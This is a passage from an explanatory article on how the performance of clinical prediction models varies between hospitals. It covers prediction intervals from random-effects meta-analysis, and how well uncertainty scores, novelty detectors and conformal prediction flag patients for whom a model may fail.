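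They therefore recommend that researchers expect performance to vary, measure how much it varies, and report the result. Researchers usually measure this variation with random-effects meta-analysis.

### Tau and the prediction interval

A random-effects meta-analysis assumes that a model's true performance varies between sites around a mean, μ, with standard deviation τ. A study at site *i* estimates the true performance there with standard error *s*ᵢ. Published results therefore differ because true performance differs between sites and because each result contains sampling error.

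Suppose researchers test a model at five hospitals and find AUROCs of 0.74, 0.76, 0.78, 0.80 and 0.82, each with a standard error of 0.01. The mean is 0.78 and the variance of the five results is 0.0010. Sampling error alone would produce a variance of 0.01² = 0.0001. Subtracting this leaves 0.0009 as the estimate of τ², so τ is 0.03.

The standard error of the mean is √(0.0010/5), or about 0.014, and 1.96 standard errors on either side give a 95% confidence interval of 0.752 to 0.808. A particular new hospital may be well above or below the average, so its interval must include tau as well:

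μ̂ ± t × √(τ̂² + SE(μ̂)²)

*A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis* (Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter, 2009) proposed this formula for studies of treatment effects. The multiplier *t* comes from the t-distribution with *k* − 2 degrees of freedom, where *k* is the number of sites. For five hospitals it is 3.18 instead of the usual 1.96, because five results give only a rough estimate of tau. *When should meta‐analysis avoid making hidden normality assumptions?* calls this adjustment ad hoc. In the example, the square root is √(0.0009 + 0.0002) = 0.033, and the prediction interval is 0.78 ± 0.106.

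| Interval | Question it answers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval, ignoring tau | What is the AUROC, if it is the same everywhere? | 0.771 to 0.789 |
| Confidence interval for the mean | What is the average AUROC across hospitals? | 0.752 to 0.808 |
| Prediction interval | What is the AUROC at one new hospital? | 0.674 to 0.886 |

The prediction interval is nearly four times as wide as the confidence interval for the mean. The larger multiplier accounts for part of the difference, but even with a multiplier of 1.96, the prediction interval would run from 0.715 to 0.845. The interval that ignores tau contains only one of the five results.

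More patients at the same five hospitals would hardly narrow the prediction interval. Even if researchers knew the true AUROC at each hospital exactly, and tau was still 0.03, the interval would narrow only from ±0.106 to ±0.105. More hospitals would narrow it up to a point, because they improve the estimates of the mean and of tau. With an unlimited number of hospitals, the confidence interval would shrink to zero width, but the prediction interval would still be about 0.72 to 0.84.

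When the standard errors differ, each site gets a weight of 1/(*s*ᵢ² + τ²). If τ is large compared with the standard errors, the weights are almost equal, and a hospital with 25,000 patients counts for little more than one with 1,000. This is reasonable when the question is how hospitals differ, because each hospital is a single example, whatever its size.

### What the average and I² leave out

Higgins and colleagues show how misleading a mean can be. They compare eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, which had no detectable variation between them, with 80 invented studies whose results vary widely. Both sets give the same mean and confidence interval, because the larger number of studies in the second set offsets their greater variation.

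Meta-analyses often report I², the share of the variation in results that comes from real differences between sites. In the five-hospital example, it is 0.0009/0.0010 = 90%. If each hospital had tested ten times as many patients, I² would be about 99%, although the hospitals would differ no more than before. I² therefore does not measure how far a hospital's own result might lie from the average.

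*Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (2026) reviewed 1,063 studies and found extreme heterogeneity in every analysis. I² stayed above 98% even among the better-conducted studies, so weak methods do not account for the variation. However, the between-study variance (τ²) differed widely across stages of care, from 0.09 to 1.04.

### How far to trust the 95%

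The formula assumes that true performance follows a normal distribution across sites. Higgins and colleagues call this a strong assumption that analysts usually make without convincing evidence. Without assuming a shape for the distribution, the best guarantee is that at least 95% of true values lie within 4.47 standard deviations of the mean. For a mean of 0.78 and a tau of 0.03, that range is 0.65 to 0.91, even if both figures are known exactly.

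Having few sites is a further difficulty. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated thousands of meta-analyses of treatment effects and checked what share of the true effects each interval covered. In a scenario with seven studies and substantial variation, the usual formulas covered at most 90% on average, while a more elaborate bootstrap method covered about 94%.

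Coverage varies widely between individual intervals around that average. With five studies, 60% of the bootstrap intervals covered more than 99% of the true effects, but a few covered only 20% to 60%, which brought the average down to 95%. A reader with a single published interval therefore cannot assume that it covers about 95% of hospitals. It probably covers more, but it may cover far fewer.

### Leaving out one hospital at a time

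Researchers with data from several hospitals can estimate tau while they develop a model, using internal-external cross-validation:

1. Set one hospital aside.
2. Develop the model on patients from all the other hospitals, repeating every step of the procedure.
3. Test this model on the hospital set aside.
4. Repeat until every hospital has served once as the test site.
5. Combine the results in a random-effects meta-analysis to estimate the mean, tau and the prediction interval.

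The researchers then develop the final model on all the patients. In ordinary cross-validation, which splits patients at random, each hospital usually supplies patients for both training and testing. A model that relies on one hospital's scanner is then tested on images from the same scanner. Setting aside whole hospitals in turn removes that advantage. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends this method over reserving a few hospitals for a single test, partly because it shows how performance varies between hospitals.

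A precise estimate of tau requires many groups. *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*, a reporting guideline, gives the example of Takada and colleagues, who compared ways of predicting heart failure using data on 871,687 people from 225 English general practices. *Generalisable prediction models for outcomes after lumbar spinal stenosis surgery* used five groups, which were Norway's four health regions and its private hospitals. Five groups give only a rough estimate of tau, and groups from one country provide no evidence about how a model would perform abroad.

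Strictly speaking, the method evaluates the procedure for developing a model rather than the final equation, which differs slightly from each equation tested. No hospital remains for testing the final equation independently.

Researchers can also bootstrap whole hospitals, drawing hospitals with replacement and including all the patients from each. *Developing more generalizable prediction models from pooled studies and large clustered data sets* explains that resampling methods need to preserve both the grouping of patients and the differences between groups. For the five hospitals above, this bootstrap gives a 95% interval of 0.756 to 0.804 for the mean AUROC. This interval is much wider than the 0.771 to 0.789 obtained by ignoring tau, but it is still a confidence interval for an average. Because every resample draws from the same five hospitals, none includes a hospital with an AUROC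 below 0.74.

### The registry of cardiovascular models

Most models have too few external validations for anyone to estimate tau reliably. In *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, Van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025) addressed this by analysing 469 cardiovascular prediction models together, using a registry kept at Tufts Medical Center in Boston. The models had 1,603 external validations in total, with a median of two per model.

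Tau averaged 0.055 across the models, with a standard deviation of 0.015. In the fitted distribution, tau lies between about 0.03 and 0.09 for 95% of models, so the variation is substantial for nearly all of them. If tau is 0.05, the prediction interval is at least about ±0.1 (1.96 × 0.05), however many validations exist. In a lay summary on Statistics Views, the researchers explain that a model with an average AUROC of 0.7 would range from 0.6, which they consider poor, to 0.8, which they consider good.

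The 2024 preprint of the study, *Empirical Evidence That There Is No Such Thing As A Validated Prediction Model*, examines successive validations of CRUSADE, a model that estimates the risk of major bleeding in patients with certain heart attacks. Its first external validation gave an AUROC of 0.82, with a confidence interval of 0.77 to 0.87. Only two of the next eight estimates fell inside that interval. The average of all nine was 0.69, with a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.76, which does not overlap the first. Tau was 0.09, and the prediction interval ran from 0.50, which is no better than chance, to 0.89. Van Leeuwen and colleagues calculated the prediction interval with a multiplier of 1.96. The larger multiplier that Higgins and colleagues recommend for nine studies would widen it to about 0.46 to 0.92.

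Some of this variation probably reflects differences in case mix rather than errors in the models, but van Leeuwen and colleagues had no individual patient data to separate the two. They also studied only the AUROC, and say calibration needs similar work.

The models in the registry date from 1990 to early 2015, so the average tau may not apply to recent machine-learning models. It may not apply to other diseases either. The four health systems that tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model provide a small but reassuring comparison. The model's AUROCs there ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, which gives a tau of about 0.046.

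### Borrowing tau from other models

The usual methods cannot estimate tau from a single validation, so they set it to zero. With two or three validations, they often estimate it as zero because sampling error alone could explain the differences between the results. The prediction interval is then no wider than the confidence interval, even though this is when the evidence is weakest. More than half of the 469 models had only one external validation, and only 15% had five or more.

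Van Leeuwen and colleagues propose an empirical Bayes method, which starts from what is typical of other models and adjusts as the model's own results arrive. In the fullest version, the analyst assumes before seeing any results that tau is probably close to 0.055 and that the model's average AUROC is probably close to 0.73, the registry average. The more validations there are, the more they change these expectations.

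For example, CRUSADE's first validation had a standard error of about 0.026, which gave a conventional interval of 0.82 ± 0.05. With tau fixed at 0.055, the result is a much less certain estimate of the model's average across hospitals, because the one hospital tested may be unusual. Combining it with the registry average of 0.73 (standard deviation 0.07) lowers the estimate to about 0.78 and gives a prediction interval of roughly 0.64 to 0.92. This interval is wide, but it contains the average of 0.69 from later studies.

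To test the method, the researchers used the first one to five validations of each model to predict the result of the next. They counted how often the new result fell inside the 95% interval, after allowing for its sampling error. Assuming tau is zero gave intervals that missed far too often, regardless of the number of validations. Estimating tau separately for each model also gave intervals that covered far too few results with one validation, and approached 95% coverage only with about five. The empirical Bayes intervals had close to 95% coverage throughout.

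Fixing tau at 0.055 worked almost as well. A hospital with one published validation and a calculator could therefore get a more realistic range than the published confidence interval. With one validation, using the registry average for the AUROC also reduced the typical prediction error by about 0.01.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation because the intervals' predictions were checked against real results. But those results all came from published validations of cardiovascular models, so the test cannot show whether the intervals would cover results from hospitals that never publish them.

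### A COVID-19 model in 24 cohorts

The Wang clinical model estimates the risk that a patient admitted with COVID-19 will die in hospital, using only age, history of hypertension and history of heart disease. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* (de Jong, Rousset and colleagues, 2022) tested it in 24 cohorts, each from one hospital, a group of hospitals or one country.

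| Measure | Average | 95% confidence interval | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (c-statistic) | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.80 | 0.63 to 0.87 |
| Observed deaths divided by expected deaths | 0.65 | 0.52 to 0.82 | 0.23 to 1.89 |
| Calibration slope | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.34 to 0.66 |

The second row matters most for a hospital that wants to use the predicted risks. On average there were 35% fewer deaths than the model predicted, and the confidence interval lies entirely below 1, which suggests that the model overstates risk on average. But at a new hospital where the model predicts 100 deaths, the prediction interval runs from 23 to 189, so the hospital cannot tell in advance whether the model will overstate or understate its patients' risk. Multiplying every prediction by 0.65 would correct the average but leave most of this uncertainty in place.

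The calibration slope is more consistent across hospitals. Its whole prediction interval lies below 1, so the predicted risks are likely to be too extreme at almost any hospital. A developer could reasonably correct this fault before the model reached a new hospital. Prediction intervals can help separate faults that a model has nearly everywhere from those that depend on the setting.

De Jong and colleagues had to approximate the model's intercept, the constant that sets the overall level of predicted risk, because the original paper had not reported it. An error in this estimate would shift the predictions in the same direction in every cohort, so it could explain part of the low average but little of the spread. The share of patients who died also varied across the study's datasets, from about 4% at a Brazilian hospital to 47% at a Chinese one.

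The 4C Mortality Score, developed on patients from 260 British hospitals, had a narrower prediction interval for the AUROC, from 0.72 to 0.86. Developing the score across many hospitals may have made its ranking of patients more stable, but only six cohorts had the data to test the score. Its calibration was no more predictable than the Wang model's, with a prediction interval of 0.21 to 2.39 for the ratio of observed to expected deaths. De Jong and colleagues recommend adjusting both models locally before routine use.

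### A pooled figure for many sepsis models

*AI-Based Sepsis Prediction in Hospitalized Adults* (Lee, Won and colleagues, 2026) pooled 34 studies of machine-learning models for sepsis. The average AUROC was 0.913, with a confidence interval of 0.887 to 0.933 and a prediction interval of 0.660 to 0.983. The calculation used a transformed scale that keeps every value between 0 and 1, so the prediction interval extends further below the average than above it.

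This interval differs in meaning from the one for the Wang model because the 34 studies tested different models. Tau therefore combines differences between models with differences between hospitals, definitions of sepsis and prediction times. The range of 0.660 to 0.983 is the expected range for an unspecified sepsis model in another study of this kind. For a hospital considering one particular model, the range could be narrower or wider.

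Some of the studies also overlapped, because fourteen used public datasets such as MIMIC and several of these tested models on the same patients. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with one study from each family of public datasets, which left 22. The prediction interval hardly changed, at 0.683 to 0.985. But removing duplicates does not make the remaining studies typical. Most of the 34 were retrospective and tested models on data from the hospitals or databases that had supplied the training patients. When a paper reported several models, Lee and colleagues could select the best-performing one that was clinically relevant.

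A prediction interval may reflect little of the variation between hospitals when most of the studies behind it use the same database. *Predictive Value of Machine Learning in Knee Osteoarthritis Progression* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) reports a pooled c-statistic of 0.773 for models that predict worsening knee osteoarthritis from clinical features, with a confidence interval of 0.727 to 0.821 and a prediction interval of 0.567 to 1.000. But 29 of the 32 studies in the review drew on the same American database, so much of the variation must come from differences in the models, the definitions of worsening and the methods of testing.

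### Whether the next hospital resembles the others

A prediction interval assumes that a model's performance at the next hospital comes from the same distribution as its performance at the hospitals already studied. Hospitals in published studies are a poor sample of hospitals in general, because they need usable electronic records and staff with time for research, and unfavourable results may never be published. In the Tufts registry, 807 of the 1,382 models had no recorded external validation.

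If the five hospitals in the earlier example are all university hospitals, tau measures how much university hospitals differ from one another. A small rural hospital might have an AUROC of 0.80 or 0.60, and we cannot tell which from the five results. Similarly, we cannot tell how well a model detects type C sepsis from a test set without type C patients. Adding fifty more university hospitals would make the interval more precise only for university hospitals.

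Supporters reply that the method does not require random sampling. Higgins and colleagues say it is a common misinterpretation that studies are drawn at random from a population of studies. In their Bayesian account, the analyst needs only to judge that the sites are exchangeable, which means expecting performance to be similar but not identical across sites, with no reason in advance to expect a higher value at one site than at another.

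If there is such a reason, they suggest including it in the analysis. For example, an analyst who expects university and rural hospitals to differ might treat hospitals as exchangeable only within each type. Van Calster and colleagues similarly suggest considering the type of centre as a predictor when developing a model.

This reply corrects a mistake about what the method assumes, but it doesn't solve the rural hospital's problem. Staff there know of several ways in which their hospital differs from the five, so they can't justify treating it as exchangeable with them. Treating the types separately requires results from at least a few rural hospitals, and if there are none, experts have to estimate the size of the difference. Exchangeability is much easier to defend for another university hospital with similar patients and equipment, and there the prediction interval is a far better forecast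 than the confidence interval.

Van Calster and colleagues imagine a model that has performed well on recent data from tens of varied locations, with little variation in performance between them. They would find this reassuring, but they say there would still be "no 100% guarantee" that the model would work in a new location.

Van Leeuwen and colleagues call the uncertainty that remains after many validations "irreducible". More results from other hospitals cannot remove it, but outcomes from the new hospital's own patients would reduce it. Both groups therefore recommend validating a model locally before using it.

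## The case for models that report their own uncertainty

Even a good prediction interval gives a hospital only a range for the model's average performance. Another approach is for the software to attach an uncertainty score to each patient's prediction, hold back the predictions with high scores, and pass those patients to a clinician. Supporters, mostly machine-learning researchers, hope to detect epistemic uncertainty about individual patients without first collecting outcomes at the new hospital.

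In the sepsis example, the hospital's main difficulty was that the test set contained no type C patients. If a score flagged every type C patient, clinicians could assess those patients themselves and use the model for the rest, for whom its sensitivity is 0.80. The hospital would then not need to know how well the model performs on type C. This works only if the score identifies the patients for whom the model fails.

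### Ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout

A model may give a patient a 0.5 probability of sepsis because half of such patients have it, or because the training data contained very few similar patients. The probability alone does not show which reason applies. Researchers try to tell the two apart by comparing several models that fit the training data.

A deep ensemble is a set of neural networks trained separately for the same task, with the same design and training data but different random starting points. Their predictions should be similar for patients like those in the training data, but may diverge for others. The average of their predicted probabilities serves as the ensemble's prediction, and the spread between those probabilities serves as a measure of epistemic uncertainty.

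Training five networks takes about five times as much computing as training one, and Monte Carlo dropout is a substitute that takes less. Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, so that the network does not depend too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn dropout off once training ends. In Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on and run the same patient's data through the network many times, with different units switched off each time. *Leveraging deep learning to infer continuous predictions from ordinal labels*, a study of medical images, used 50 passes per image and compares the procedure to querying an ensemble of slightly different models. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* tried between 10 and 200 passes and used 100.

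The spread can also be expressed as a number of patients, called the effective sample size. A proportion of 0.2 measured on four patients has a standard error of 0.2, so a predicted risk of 0.2 with that standard error carries about as much information as the outcomes of four similar patients. In *Effective sample size for individual risk predictions*, Thomassen, Hackmann and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to five types of model that predict death within 30 days of a heart attack. The models had broadly similar discrimination and calibration, but their effective sample sizes varied widely, and the median for a random forest was only four.

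### Splitting the entropy of a prediction

Entropy measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no prediction in bits. For a probability *p*, it is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

This is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and falls to 0 as *p* approaches 0 or 1. If the members of an ensemble give probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, with average p̄, the total splits into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(pᵢ) + disagreement

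The average entropy of the members serves as the aleatoric part, because it is the uncertainty that remains even if one member is exactly right. The rest serves as the epistemic part, which is zero only when all the members give the same probability. Statisticians call this part the mutual information between the outcome and the choice of model.

| Members' probabilities of sepsis | Total (bits) | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
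|---|---|---|---|
| One at 0.9, one at 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Both at 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| All at 0.99, for an unfamiliar patient | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The average prediction is 0.5 in both of the top rows, so a user who saw only that average could not distinguish them, but one who also saw the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty could. When the members give 0.9 and 0.1, at least one of them is badly wrong, and more data might show which. When both give 0.5, more patients of the same kind would not help.

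In the bottom row, the ensemble gives a nearly certain prediction for a patient unlike any in the training data. The members agree because they learned the same rule from the same patients and extend it in the same way. If type C sepsis produces blood results that resemble those of uninfected patients, every member may give a type C patient a very low risk. Their agreement is evidence that they are right only to the extent that they could have disagreed. In Young's example of the two patient groups, an ensemble would show the full bit of epistemic uncertainty about group 1 only if half its members assumed that *J* is 0 and half that it is 1. Nothing in the group 0 data makes training produce such a mixture.

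The two parts are also hard to separate in practice. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) split the uncertainty estimates of twelve methods into aleatoric and epistemic parts on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. The rank correlation between the parts ranged from 0.78 to 0.99 across methods. Some correlation is unavoidable because ambiguous images are also rarer in the training data, but they estimated this correlation at no more than 0.45. A high epistemic score therefore often means only that the case is difficult.

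### Novelty scores

A novelty score measures how unusual a patient's data are, without using the predicted outcome. Some scores use a distance, such as the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a patient is from the average training patient, adjusting for how much each variable varies and how the variables move together.

Suppose two blood pressure readings have a correlation of 0.8 in the training data. A patient whose readings are both 1.5 standard deviations above average has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.6. If one of the readings is instead 1.5 standard deviations below average, the distance is 4.7, because that combination of readings is very rare even though neither is unusual on its own. A simpler score is the patient's distance from the most similar patients in the training data.

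Other scores estimate density, or how common data like the patient's are in the source population. Some methods fit a probability distribution to the training patients' data and flag any patient who falls where the density is low. An autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's data and then reconstructs them, estimates this indirectly. It learns to reconstruct typical patients' data well, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the patient is unusual.

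### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible answers, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the right one. The usual version, split conformal prediction, needs a calibration sample of patients with known outcomes whom the developers did not use for training. For a model that predicts death in hospital, with a target of 90%, the steps are as follows:

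1. Give each calibration patient a score equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. Bad predictions get high scores.
2. Sort the scores. With 99 patients, take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new patient, include every outcome whose score would be no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.7, the set includes each outcome with a predicted probability of at least 0.3. A patient with a 0.1 risk of death gets the set "survives", and a patient with a 0.4 risk gets "survives or dies". A clinician can refer patients whose set contains both outcomes. With a threshold below 0.5, some patients get an empty set, because neither outcome is probable enough.

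The guarantee depends on exchangeability, the condition that Higgins and colleagues apply to hospitals. Here it means that any of the 100 patients, the 99 in the calibration sample and the new one, could equally well have been the new patient. The new patient's score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has at least a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, though its prediction sets will be larger.

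Patients at another hospital are generally not exchangeable with the calibration sample, so the guarantee no longer holds. Importance weighting of the calibration patients can restore it, but only if the overlap and stability conditions are met. The 90% is also an average over all patients, so it is not guaranteed for patients who die or for any other group.

### Evidence that uncertainty scores help

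*Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) tested uncertainty scores as a safety layer for a neural network trained on Mexican COVID-19 data. The researchers updated the network every quarter and used Monte Carlo dropout to measure its epistemic uncertainty about each patient. They flagged patients whose scores were above the 95th percentile of scores in the training window.

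The model performed better on unflagged patients than on flagged ones for every combination of training and test period. Its performance on unflagged patients hardly changed over time, and most of its errors were among the flagged patients. The method needed no retraining and no outcomes from the later period. But how much it would help a hospital depends on the number of referrals. The threshold flags 5% of patients like those in the training window, but it could flag many more if the patient population changes a lot, and a flag that covers most patients will catch most errors even if it is uninformative.

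Lakara and Valdenegro-Toro (2022), in *Disentangled Uncertainty and Out of Distribution Detection in Medical Generative Models*, trained a model to convert one type of brain MRI scan into another. They then gave it CT scans of the brain and photographs of faces, which it was not meant to handle. In most cases, epistemic uncertainty rose while aleatoric uncertainty stayed in a similar range. They conclude that epistemic uncertainty can reveal out-of-distribution inputs.

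Their detection results are more mixed. The AUROC here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen familiar one. Flipout and DropConnect are related to dropout, but they vary the strength of a network's connections instead of switching off units.

| Method | CT scans, epistemic | Faces, epistemic | CT scans, aleatoric | Faces, aleatoric |
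|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.77 |
| Flipout | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.62 |
| Ensemble of five | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| DropConnect | 0.65 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

Monte Carlo dropout detected CT scans well, but its aleatoric score worked just as well as its epistemic one. The ensemble's uncertainty scores did not distinguish photographs of faces from brain scans, and DropConnect usually assigned lower uncertainty to the faces. This should have been an easy test, since hospital staff would notice a photograph of a face without any software.

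### The intensive care experiment of 2020

Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà (2020), in *Trust Issues*, ran an early test on realistic groups of patients. They used 21,139 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III, a database from one Boston hospital, and 38,072 from eICU, which covers many US hospitals. The task was to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of data, and about 13% of patients in each database died. The methods included single networks, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian network, three kinds of ensemble, an autoencoder and a simple density model.

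The researchers left one group of patients at a time out of the training data, then checked whether the models were less certain about that group. The groups included newborns, emergency admissions, planned admissions, women, Black patients and patients with kidney failure or epilepsy. Only the newborns stood out as unfamiliar. For every other group, all the methods failed to separate unfamiliar patients from familiar ones, although the two density-based methods failed less badly.

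Most of the networks had an AUROC of about 0.85 for predicting death in MIMIC-III as a whole. When trained without emergency patients, the models scored only 0.71 to 0.74 on them, and their uncertainty scores hardly distinguished these patients from those like the training data. A hospital relying on those scores would have received poor predictions with little warning. Part of the drop may be due to the small training set that remained, since emergency patients made up 87% of the data.

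Ulmer and colleagues also multiplied one randomly chosen variable by 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000, as a faulty sensor or a typing error might. Most of the models became more certain as the values became more extreme. A classifier is least certain near the boundary between classes, so a patient with an impossible value can end up far from that boundary, where the classifier is highly confident. The members of an ensemble have slightly different boundaries, which widens the uncertain zone but does not extend it to all the regions without data.

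Finally, they treated each database as unfamiliar to models trained on the other. The density-based methods detected the change best. But networks trained on one database still predicted death in the other with an AUROC of about 0.87, so the change did little harm. A perfect novelty detector would have referred every patient to a clinician even though the model ranked their risk of death well.

### Later results on near and far patients

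*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023) repeated this kind of test with newer methods. It compared 7 density-based detectors and 17 that work on top of a trained model, using data from 54,826 patients in eICU and 18,180 in MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III.

Detecting patients from the other database is now nearly a solved problem. An autoencoder trained on eICU patients detected MIMIC-IV patients with an AUROC of 0.965, and one trained on MIMIC-IV patients detected eICU patients with an AUROC of 0.998. Among the detectors that use a trained model, those based on distance did best. A transformer, a newer network design, largely avoided the false confidence that Ulmer and colleagues had found in older designs.

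Unfamiliar patients within the same database are still hard to detect. When the training data contained only patients over 70, the autoencoder recognised younger ones with an AUROC of 0.50 in eICU and 0.57 in MIMIC-IV. For ethnic groups missing from the eICU training data, the AUROC was 0.55. The autoencoder did better when the training data came only from the heart unit, recognising patients from other care units with an AUROC of 0.79.

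The contrast suggests that the detectors pick up differences in record-keeping more easily than differences in patients. The inputs included how often staff took each measurement, which depends on a hospital's routines as well as on how ill the patient is. A flag that responds mainly to such routines would go off for almost every patient at a new hospital. Once that hospital's records counted as familiar, the flag would miss the unusual patients among them.

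### The argument that detectors answer the wrong question

Better methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs may not be enough. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that trying to detect such inputs with a model trained only on familiar ones is misconceived. A hospital wants to know whether a patient comes from a different population, but the usual scores measure something else, and refining them does not change that.

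Distance scores usually measure how far a new input's internal features, the numbers a network computes just before its final prediction, are from those of the training data. But a network learns only the features needed for its task. Li, Lu and colleagues trained one to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Its training had not required it to separate cats from dogs, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of only 0.54. Similarly, if a sepsis model's training data contain no type C patients, its training does not require it to learn what distinguishes them from uninfected patients.

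Scores based on a model's predicted probabilities measure uncertainty about which label to choose. This uncertainty may be high for a familiar patient with borderline results and low for an unfamiliar patient whose predicted diagnosis is wrong. When Li, Lu and colleagues set the threshold for 14 image models so that 95% of familiar images passed, an average of more than 60% of unfamiliar images also passed.

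Measuring disagreement between models does not solve this. As the training set grows, the plausible models converge and disagree less on all inputs, including unfamiliar ones. With unlimited familiar data, the disagreement would vanish even though some patients would still be unfamiliar. In an experiment with three classes of image, detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the researchers added training data. This is the practical counterpart of Young's result that adding patients from group 0 provides no information about group 1.

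Density models measure how common an input is in the familiar population, not whether it is more likely to come from another one. In one example, a single measurement is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in the familiar population and 2 in the unfamiliar one, and a standard deviation of 1 in both. A perfect density model flags values far from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. Flagging only high values gives 0.92, but this requires knowing in advance that values in the unfamiliar population tend to be higher. If their mean were −2, the same rule would give 0.08.

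Developers can also show a model examples of unfamiliar inputs during training. This works when the examples resemble the inputs the model later receives, which is hard to ensure for patients nobody has anticipated. It can also make the model less accurate on other inputs. In one experiment, training a model to be uncertain about unfamiliar images lowered its accuracy by more than 10% on altered versions of familiar ones. Li, Lu and colleagues therefore ask developers to decide whether a model should detect a change in its inputs or stay accurate despite it. Staying accurate is usually the better goal for images from another hospital's scanner.

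Most of their experiments used everyday photographs, and many involved new classes of object. A new class is comparable to a disease missing from a diagnostic model's list. The comparison works less well for a mortality model, because every patient either survives or dies, however unfamiliar they are. But the confusion between a difficult patient and an unfamiliar one affects both kinds of model, and the results of Ulmer and colleagues are what we would expect from this argument.

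### What an imperfect flag can still do

Supporters can reply that a hospital needs fewer wrong predictions, whether or not it knows which population a patient came from. A flag can reduce those errors even if it cannot detect that a patient comes from an unfamiliar population. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in 1,000 patients, and the flag refers 200 patients who account for 60 of the errors. The error rate among the other 800 is then 5%, compared with 10% among all 1,000.

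Meijerink, Cinà and Tonutti provide some evidence for this reply in *Uncertainty Estimation for Classification and Risk Prediction on Medical Tabular Data* (2020). They ran a similar experiment on the same 21,139 MIMIC-III stays and also found that ensembles were poor at recognising missing groups. But the ensembles tended to be less certain about the groups for which they predicted badly. Those trained without emergency patients were less certain about these patients and ranked them relatively poorly, while those trained without planned admissions were confident about the missing group and ranked it very well. Meijerink and colleagues think this link with performance is probably more important than detecting novelty.

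The link is not dependable. Later that year, Ulmer and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, found that uncertainty gave almost no warning for emergency admissions. The benefit of dropping uncertain patients also depended on how Meijerink and colleagues trained the models. When they gave extra weight to the smaller group of patients who died, the AUROC rose as they removed the most uncertain predictions. Without this weighting, it fell, because the model was most certain about patients who survived, so removing uncertain predictions removed most of the deaths.

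Complicated methods add little for this purpose. Meijerink and colleagues doubt that anyone would want to exclude more than 20% of patients, and at that level an ensemble was only slightly better than the plain probability from a single network. Mucsányi and colleagues found that most of their methods performed almost equally well when allowed to abstain. The Mahalanobis score, which was the best at detecting altered images, could not separate correct predictions from incorrect ones on ordinary images. A hospital that wants to catch both unfamiliar patients and doubtful predictions would therefore need two scores.

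The overall error rate can also fall while the rate for unfamiliar patients stays the same. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 patients belong to an unfamiliar group, and the model is wrong about 30 of them. If the flag refers only 10 of the 50, including 6 of the errors, the model is still wrong about 24 of the remaining 40, or 60%, as before. The overall error rate of 5% does not show this, and nobody can calculate the 60% until the group's outcomes are known.

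Referral also means that a hospital must evaluate the model and clinicians together. The published sensitivity describes the model's predictions for all patients, but clinicians will judge the patients it refers. Whether this combination does better depends on whether clinicians have time for the referred patients and how well they judge them, since these cases may be difficult for clinicians too.

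### Conformal prediction at new hospitals

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal prediction on 106,488 patients from 82 eICU hospitals. The models used data from the first day in intensive care to predict death in hospital. In each of ten rounds, the researchers used separate hospitals for training, calibration and testing, so the exchangeability assumption was doubtful. They also set separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement, such as urine output, because hospitals differ in what they record.

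One of the models, built from decision trees, produced prediction sets that were meant to contain the true outcome for 90% of patients. At the new hospitals, they contained it for 89.5%. But among patients who died, only 16.1% had a set that included death. Overall coverage can stay near the target because deaths are rare. For example, if one patient in ten died, covering 97.7% of survivors and 16.1% of deaths would give 89.5% overall.

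Overall coverage gives almost no information about coverage among patients who die. When You and colleagues multiplied the predicted odds of death by 4 and recalibrated, coverage among patients who died rose to 59.3%. When they divided the odds by 4 instead, it fell to 2.4%. Overall coverage stayed between 89.4% and 89.6%, and the AUROC did not change. This weakness is not specific to new hospitals, because the guarantee does not apply separately to patients who die.

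Separate thresholds for each outcome and level of risk raised coverage among deaths to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients got a set containing both death and survival, which gives a clinician no information about the outcome. If every such set led to a referral, clinicians would have to assess nearly two thirds of the patients themselves.

Good coverage across several hospitals can also hide coverage errors within each one. You and colleagues construct an example with two hospitals and two groups of patients, in which each group has exactly 90% coverage overall. At one hospital, coverage is 80% for the first group and 100% for the second, and at the other hospital these figures are reversed. In the real data, their separate thresholds brought coverage closer to the target when they pooled the hospitals, but much of this improvement disappeared when they examined each hospital individually.

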